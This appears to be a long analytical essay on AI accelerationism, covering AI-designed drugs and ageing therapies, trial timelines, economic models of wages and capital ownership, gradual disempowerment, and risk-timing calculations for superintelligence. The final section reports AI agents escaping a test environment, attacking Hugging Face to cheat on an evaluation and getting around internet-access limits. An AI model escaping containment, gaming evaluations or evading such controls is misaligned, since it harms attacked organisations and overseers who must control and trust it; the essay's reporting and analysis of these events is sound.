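AI has so far shown little sign of making drugs more likely to work in people. Phase 2 trials of AI-discovered drugs have failed about as often as other phase 2 trials, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. But the 2024 analysis behind this comparison found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. AI may be good at designing safe molecules, but a safe molecule still fails in phase 2 if it is aimed at the wrong target.

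Insilico's rentosertib has the best results yet. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that patients survive for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Insilico used AI to choose both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. Going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, compared with the usual three to five years cited in *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* warns that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself.

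*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 17 patients to a placebo and 18 to each of three doses, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml with the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

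A change of about 80 ml is large enough to matter to patients, but with so few in the trial, chance could explain the result. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that the drug caused none of the seven cases. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

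The phase 3 trial should settle whether the drug works. It will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient received a dose in September 2026, 15 months after the phase 2a results came out. That gap was almost as long as the whole search for the drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

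The company also says the drug lowered patients' biological age on six ageing clocks, which estimate a person's age from measurements of the body. Rentosertib may slow ageing, but it also reduces inflammation, which tends to increase with age, so a clock could show a lower age because the patients' lungs were less inflamed.

### Making old cells young again

A more direct approach to ageing uses the work of Shinya Yamanaka, a Japanese biologist who showed in 2006 that a few proteins can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, which can become any kind of cell. These proteins, called Yamanaka factors, reset the cell's epigenetic marks, the chemical tags that determine which genes it uses. Full reprogramming makes a cell lose its specialised function. Partial reprogramming switches the factors on for a limited time, in the hope of making a skin or nerve cell younger without that loss.

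OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Sam Altman has invested, used AI to improve the factors. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4b micro, a small model trained largely on protein data, had redesigned two of them, SOX2 and KLF4. In laboratory dishes, cells treated with the new versions made more than fifty times as much of certain stem-cell markers as cells treated with the natural proteins, and showed less DNA damage. Over 30 percent of the SOX2 designs and nearly half of the KLF4 designs beat the originals, a high success rate for proteins that differ so much from natural ones.

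These results are good evidence that AI can design useful proteins. They are much weaker evidence about ageing, because stem-cell markers show that a cell is losing its old identity, and partial reprogramming is supposed to avoid that loss. A more powerful factor might make treatment quicker, or it might make it easier to reprogram cells too far and cause cancer.

The first human trial uses the natural versions of three Yamanaka factors. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that Life Biosciences, a Boston company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, treated its first patient in June 2026. Doctors inject the eye with a disabled virus, which carries the genes for the factors into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The patient then takes the antibiotic doxycycline, which switches the genes on for eight weeks. According to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy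 makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*, the company chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there, and left out the fourth Yamanaka factor because of its links to cancer. It plans to treat about 18 people.

In October, Life Biosciences (2026) published results for the first three patients, all with glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys these nerve cells. None had a serious adverse event within 56 days, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two also did better on a test of seeing points of light across their field of vision, with at least 28 percent of the points improving by more than 4 decibels.

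The trial had no control group, and people often do better on this test with practice, so the results mainly support going on to the next dose. Sinclair argues that ageing comes largely from lost epigenetic information rather than irreversible damage. If the treatment restores sight in a controlled trial, that would be some of the first evidence from people for his theory. Treating the whole body would be much harder, because the genes would have to reach many kinds of cell and each might need a different dose.

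### The dispute over Claude's enzyme

Amodei expects AI to multiply the rate of discovery tenfold, which would require it to find things that people would have taken years to find. In September 2026 Anthropic announced what looked like an example. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing, and Amodei suggested it could be a new way to edit genes.

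Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings, but it had shared key results with Claude, which it had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these results. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

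Outsiders can't check either account without Anthropic's training records. If the company is right, Claude found in a day something a specialist team had thought worth years of study, but if Mestre is right, Claude may only have repeated what his team told it. His claim makes it more likely that the pattern is real, since two groups would then have seen it.

The dispute matters less for medicine than for Claude's reputation. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and to find out, researchers have to make the molecules and test them in cells. If they found a useful editing tool, they would then need to turn it into a treatment and put it through the same trials as any other.

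### Why trials against ageing take so long

A glaucoma trial can measure sight and a lung disease trial can measure breathing, but the result that matters for a drug against ageing is how long people stay healthy and alive. Researchers would like to use a biomarker instead, a measurement that changes soon after treatment and reliably predicts survival. Regulators have not yet accepted any biomarker for this purpose in ageing trials.

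Without a substitute measure, a trial has to count deaths, and how long that takes depends on the participants' age. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth from the first day. A trial needs about 630 deaths to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, according to a standard formula. If the risk of death is 1 percent a year at age 60 and doubles every eight years, a trial of 10,000 people aged 70 would reach that number in under three years. With 10,000 people aged 40, it would take more than 17 years. Volunteers tend to be healthier than average, so real trials would probably take longer.

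A cut of a fifth equals only about two and a half years of ageing. Nobody could prove a doubling of the lifespan this way. If a 60-year-old started treatment in 2030 and lived to 150, the proof would come in 2120. Amodei concedes in a footnote that medicine might double the lifespan within his forecast of five to ten years without anyone knowing yet.

His argument about large effects helps here, though. If a treatment completely stopped the yearly rise in a 60-year-old's risk of death, a trial with 10,000 participants, half of them untreated, would probably show a clear difference within six years. It couldn't show whether the effect would last for decades, but people who were already 60 might reasonably decide not to wait to find out.

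### Simulations, ageing clocks and faster approval

Accelerationists hope to avoid much of this delay by testing treatments on a computer. Kurzweil expects AI to simulate biology, and Amodei thinks that simulations, or better experiments on cells and animals, could reduce the number of human trials. AlphaFold, an AI system, can predict a protein's shape without a slow experiment, but predicting what a drug will do to a whole body over 30 years is far harder. A reliable simulation should also raise the success rate in phase 2 trials, where AI-discovered drugs have so far shown no clear improvement. To check a simulation of ageing, researchers would need to compare its predictions with results from people who had been treated and followed for many years. Records of people who took common drugs for decades could provide part of that test, but new treatments have no such records.

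Amodei thinks a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing researchers lack. He wants one that nobody can game, since a measurement that predicts well often stops doing so once people start trying to change it. Grey hair, for example, indicates age fairly well, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. The same problem arose in heart medicine in the 1980s. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. A large trial later found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on the placebo.

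Another biomarker, the amount of HIV in the blood, predicted well whether patients would fall ill, so regulators used it to approve new drugs faster. Ageing clocks could become as useful, but only after several trials have shown that treatments which turn a clock back also lengthen life. The first effective drugs would therefore need slow trials, but later drugs could be tested much faster. Rentosertib's effect on six clocks can't provide this evidence until researchers also know whether the patients live longer.

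Faster approval has the most practical support. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. The process was fast partly because companies ran several steps at the same time and governments shared the financial risk. But the virus was infecting so many people that the trials could show a benefit within months. Deaths from ageing occur more slowly, and no reform can change that, so a trial that counts them would take longer.

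Reform could still remove much of the waiting before and after treatment in a trial. Each patient in the rentosertib trial takes the drug for 52 weeks, but getting it approved will take at least three years. Most of the remaining time goes on recruiting patients, analysing the results and reviewing the application. AI and simpler rules could shorten these steps without weakening the test.

Shortening the treatment period would be harder to justify. Someone with pulmonary fibrosis may have only a few years to live and can reasonably accept a risky drug. A healthy 50-year-old might take a drug against ageing for decades, and a side effect that appears only after ten years could shorten life by more than the drug extends it.

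## What would happen to work, income and power

Most adults now get their income by working, and people who lived to 150 would need an income for much longer. Accelerationists expect AI to make goods so plentiful that people no longer have to work. But in several economic models of that future, wages fall even as output grows rapidly, and most people come to depend on what they own or what their government pays them.

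### Abundance, new jobs and universal income

According to Fortune, Elon Musk expects AI to surpass "the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030, and humanoid robots to eventually outnumber people. He thinks AI could already do half or more of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", and that saving for retirement won't matter. He wants the US government to pay everyone a "universal high income". He reasons that robots and AI would produce so much that costs would fall until everyone could live well, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPrize Foundation, likewise presents abundance as a natural consequence of AI.

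Sam Altman has supported a basic income too, as well as a "Universal Basic Compute" plan to give Americans a share of computing power. But he also expects new kinds of work. In *The Gentle Singularity* he accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but said that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. Other accelerationists expect one person with AI to run a company that would once have needed a staff. The number of one-person firms in the United States has been rising.

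In a post quoted in Straight Arrow's *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you*, Musk conceded that he was less sure how people would find meaning once nobody had to work.

### How wages could fall while output rises

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines take over simple tasks first and harder ones later. The tasks complement one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so the economy needs enough of each. On any task that machines can do, one unit of machinery does the same work as one unit of labour. Once machines can do everything, output is

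Y = A(K + L)

where K is the amount of machinery, L is the amount of labour, and A is what one unit of either produces. An extra worker then adds exactly A to output, so no employer will pay more than that.

The table applies their equations to an economy with one unit of labour. The first row uses their starting values, which set both A and the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.5.

| Tasks machines can do | Machinery | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
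|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 percent | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66 percent |
| 70 percent | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46 percent |
| 82 percent | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18 percent |
| 82 percent | 9.2 | 4.75 | 1.44 | 30 percent |
| 100 percent | 9.2 | 5.10 | 0.50 | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 46 | 23.50 | 0.50 | 2 percent |

Between the first row and the third, output rises by 31 percent and wages fall by 64 percent. Wages are lowest when 18 percent of tasks still need people, because so many workers have crowded into those tasks that any extra ones have to compete with machines. In the fourth row, the economy has doubled its machinery without automating anything more. The new machines are useful only if people do more of the remaining tasks, so workers become scarce again and wages recover.

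In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they start to recover around the ninth year. In another, machines can do every task within five years, and wages collapse after about three years and stay low.

Wages stay down only because the level of technology, A, never changes. If AI also improves technology, A rises and wages rise with it. A shortage of land or minerals lowers wages, because it holds back the investment that keeps workers scarce. Wages would also keep growing if a society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

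Altman's hope for new kinds of work is harder to sustain in this model, because Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, for example, but it consisted of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. In the time of Altman's farmer, no machine could do the jobs that came next, but a machine that could do every component of human work could do new jobs as soon as someone invented them.

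Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful. He agrees that labour's share of income would shrink towards zero and that wages would depend on the cost of the computing needed to do a person's work. But he proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, some workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AGI and producing as they used to, so the economy couldn't have been using them efficiently.

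This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier economy in Restrepo's proof has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers without machines would earn 0.50, the same as their wage after the collapse, so a fall from 1.40 to 0.50 is compatible with Restrepo's result. He also notes that the argument fails if workers in the zone need land or energy that the AGI economy is bidding for, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources.

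### Who would own the machines

If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, everyone would be about 11 times as rich in the last row of the table as in the first. But ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent own no stocks. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. As more income comes from capital, the distribution of income will look more like the distribution of wealth.

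Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them, so accumulating capital used to lower its return and raise wages. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their workers more productive.

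Their remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because capital can move. If investors earn 5 percent a year and send all their new investment to a country with lower taxes, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much capital as the one with higher taxes. At 100 percent a year, it takes less than a year.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a long way but doubts that it will approach 100 percent. That would require investors to keep finding new machines worth buying no matter how many exist. He points out that fast progress makes older machines obsolete, which lowers the return on owning them. He argues that until labour's share vanishes, taxing capital will hurt workers by reducing investment.

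The table supports each side at a different stage of automation. When machines can do 82 percent of tasks, a tax that halved the stock of machinery from 9.2 to 4.6 would cut wages from 1.44 to 0.50. When machines can do everything, the amount of machinery no longer affects wages, so the same tax would not lower them. A government trying to prevent poverty could therefore cause it by introducing the tax too early.

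Whether a government could afford a universal high income also depends on timing. The economist Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, says it would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. In the example, restoring workers' original income after full automation would take a payment of 0.90, which is 39 percent of the owners' income if the economy still has 4.6 units of machinery, 20 percent with 9.2 units and 4 percent with 46. Sanyal could therefore be right about a government that tried it soon. A government that waited for the growth Musk expects might be able to afford it, but workers would have to manage without the payment until then.

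Even then, some things would stay scarce. Semafor jokes that Musk's good life comes with a penthouse. Robots can build more apartments, but each building has only one top floor, and giving everyone more money would just raise the price of living there.

Governments would also need new sources of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI able to do virtually all work may erode the two main things that states tax, labour income and human consumption. They suggest relying more on consumption taxes at first. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, advises governments against changing what they tax on the assumption that labour income will decline.

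### What the employment figures show so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its data to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into five groups.

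They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

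Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly helps people with their own tasks. Young workers may be more affected because AI has learned what textbooks teach, which is most of what a beginner has to offer, but has less of the judgement that comes with experience.

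Economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

Remote work could also explain the gap, because many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home and firms may find beginners harder to train remotely. But the gap persists when the three economists control for remote work. They also argue that remote work doesn't predict a difference between young and experienced workers, which is less convincing because beginners need the most supervision and could therefore be hurt more by working remotely. Their better evidence is that the losses are concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks, a pattern that remote work wouldn't explain.

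Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when the comparison is limited to occupations that require similar schooling. Either something other than AI is hurting educated young workers, or AI is hurting them because it has absorbed the knowledge they were taught. Part of the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Those effects began in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

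Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Even if it did, the figures couldn't show whether a larger transition is coming. Employers might need fewer beginners and stop cutting once they reach that number. The stability of other jobs isn't reassuring either, because in Korinek and Suh's model automation raises wages at first and lowers them only later. Falling pay and employment among experienced workers would be much stronger evidence that this later stage had begun. The rehiring that Marcus points to is some evidence against a larger transition, and a Wall Street Journal report he quotes attributes it partly to AI's costs and limitations.

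### Whether people would keep their influence

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, see this as a political danger. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without human work. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public therefore has to keep it fed, educated and fairly cooperative.

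AI could weaken the influence people have as workers and consumers. Workers who are easy to replace can't win much by striking, and people without wages have less to spend. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace more people. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

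Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps through a universal income, but the economy increasingly serves purposes they didn't choose. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. A universal high income would not resolve their worry, because whoever pays it could stop paying.

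*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If weak links keep human work necessary, people will keep much of their bargaining power. They may also keep political influence even if they are no longer economically useful. In most democracies, for example, politicians take care not to offend pensioners. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison. Several have never had to offer their citizens a real vote, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are strong before it arrives, though Norway still needs its people to run the country.

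Trammell and Patel also think democracy could last. They compare deliberately preserving people's power to going to the gym once work no longer keeps anyone fit. They also argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them, and that AI may make the ability to destroy widespread. But a public that could get its way only by threatening disaster would endanger itself, and they concede that a government with a robot army could put down revolts far more easily.

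The founders of e/acc distrust hierarchies and would rather have many developers competing than a few approved ones. Accelerationists argue that if AI is cheap and widely available, no company or government can keep the benefits to itself, and people can use their own systems to compete with large institutions or resist them.

Competition protects people from a monopolist, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account it also pushes people out, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that lets its AI decide. The pressure grows with the number of rivals, so a thousand competing companies could hand control to AI as surely as one, and perhaps faster. Open access to AI models also doesn't give anyone the chips and power stations to run them, so the accelerationist answer works only if ownership of those spreads too.

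### Joining the machines

Ray Kurzweil proposes that people merge with machines, so that AI adds to human ability instead of competing with it. He advises a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes AI as "a way of us expanding who we are". He believes that expanding how we think is what makes us human.

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the person who starts this process would survive it. Fortune quotes her warning that "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you". Her objection applies even if a chip can be conscious, because the enhanced mind might belong to someone new, in which case the original person would have died without noticing.

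Kurzweil expects merging with AI to expand human intelligence millions of times over. If he is right, the biological brain will do about a millionth of the thinking, and it is unclear why the result should count as the original person any more than a company counts as its founder. Someone who used the connection only to look things up, as people now use a phone, would avoid this problem but gain much less.

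Defenders of the merger can reply that people change enormously between the ages of five and fifty without dying, because each stage grows out of the last and keeps its memories and aims. A slow enough merger could meet that condition. That still leaves Schneider's worry that nobody could learn whether the person survives by trying it, because the enhanced person would remember agreeing to the procedure and would sincerely report having survived either way.

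## Whether to hurry or to slow down

If AI will one day cure most diseases and slow ageing, delaying it means more people will die before they can benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, "a form of murder".

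The comparison with murder leaves out the people a new technology might kill. A regulator who holds back a drug for testing also lets some patients die whom the drug could have saved, but the tests keep dangerous drugs off the market. Whether haste saves lives overall depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and on whether waiting would make one less likely.

### The simplest calculation

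Suppose someone with 40 years left has to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the launch succeeds, this person will live another 1,000 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is p, launching gives the person an average of (1 − p) × 1,000 more years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below 96 percent.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that people would live equally long on average with or without superintelligence if launching it carried a 97 percent risk of killing them. The figure is so high because he assumes that, after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. He doesn't recommend taking a 97 percent risk, but he compares the launch to risky heart surgery rather than Russian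 roulette, since a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway.

The highest acceptable risk falls considerably if the gain is smaller or less certain. If superintelligence would give people 60 years instead of 40, it would be 33 percent. If a successful launch had only a 10 percent chance of bringing the 1,000 years and otherwise left people with 40, the average would be 136 years and the highest acceptable risk 71 percent. With a 1 percent chance, it would be 19 percent.

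Most people also don't value their lives by the average number of years. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although the toss wouldn't change the average number of years they have left.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

In practice people can also launch later, after more work on safety. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any one year in Bostrom's model, which ignores the rise in risk with age. Waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when

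yearly fall in p > 0.025 × (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the chance of dying during the year multiplied by the chance that the launch would have worked. If p is 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points a year.

The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated from the same model, shows the risk at which waiting longer stops being worthwhile. The yearly reductions are proportional, so a 10 percent reduction lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent.

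| Yearly reduction in risk | Start at 5 percent | Start at 20 percent | Start at 50 percent | Start at 80 percent | Stop waiting at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1 percent |

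Nobody has measured the starting risk or the rate at which safety work reduces it, so we can't use the table to work out how long to wait. It does show that hurrying makes sense in this model if the risk is already low or if waiting would hardly reduce it.

The best delay depends on people's preferences as much as on the facts. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay in the table is zero. If people value each year of life 3 percent less for every year they have to wait for it, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. If each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before as well, it becomes 4.4 years.

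Bostrom prefers to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before putting it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use its help. But this assumes that the developers can keep the system contained while they study it, and that competitors give them the time.

A single launch date for superintelligence can't suit everyone. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying during a year's delay, while an 84-year-old might have an 8 percent chance. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. That would also expose young people to a risk they have much less reason to take.

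### How much risk wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for economic growth. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent for each year people use it, but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. The 10 percent gain is larger, so people should use the AI.

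As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using the AI when

v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. With these numbers, they should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of well-being however rich they are. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich, accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't start at either value of γ, because g/δ is then 5 and v is already 6. Jones says he made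 up both yearly risk figures for illustration.

In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. The table shows the highest risk they should accept. A singularity here means infinite consumption, and the last two columns also assume that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10 percent growth | Singularity | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
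|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent | 27 percent |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Longer life can justify a larger risk because it directly offsets the danger of an early death.

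The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on longer lives than on wealth, unless γ is close to 1. This is a problem for accelerationists, because no treatment has yet been shown to slow ageing in people, and trials may take many years. If AI soon made people rich but took decades to lengthen their lives, the lower figures would be the better guide.

### If future generations count

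Both calculations so far mainly concern people alive today or the next few generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers everyone who could ever live. He estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for speed.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that someone who gives future lives full weight should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years would lose a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

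Counting future people doesn't always favour delay, though. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end civilization, and superintelligence might help prevent them. If waiting raised those dangers more than it lowered the danger from AI, Bostrom's argument would favour going faster.

Jones also finds a case in which concern for future generations supports taking a larger risk. When he gives those generations more weight, the acceptable risk for a singularity with γ at 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. But this calculation compares using AI now with never using it. If people could get the same benefit a few years later at a lower risk, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay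 may be best while the risk can still be reduced.

### The case for slowing down

Some of the people who most want a slowdown agree with accelerationists about how fast AI will progress. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent and said in November that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. With γ at 2, Hinton's estimate is above the maximum acceptable risk in Jones's model if AI brings infinite wealth, but below the maximum if AI also halves the death rate.

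On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later more than 1,300. The programmer Simon Willison lists Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

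The signers didn't ask anyone to stop yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. They think no company can slow the industry alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. An agreement could change this only if the companies could check that their rivals were keeping to it.

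They are most worried about AI that automates AI research. Ord argues that this automation would probably speed up AI's abilities more than safety research or society's response. He adds that a system with the wrong aims could pass them on to every system it helped to build, and that larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from moderately powerful ones. He suggests limits such as a maximum increase in ability per month or compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

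On September 12, Amodei went further than the letter in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". On-site evaluators would help with the checking problem, but they wouldn't by themselves slow any company down.

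### The Hugging Face attack and the pauses

In July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A METR investigation published in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

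Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Both points count against the idea that AI had begun to pursue its own goals. But a system can be dangerous without goals of its own, and being able to shut it down is much less useful if nobody knows for a week that they need to. OpenAI's technical report says the company found out on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out an attack from July 11 to 13.

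OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations in badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

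People who want a slowdown take these events as evidence that companies are already losing control of their systems during testing. This also weakens Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and study it before release, because the study itself could be the dangerous stage.

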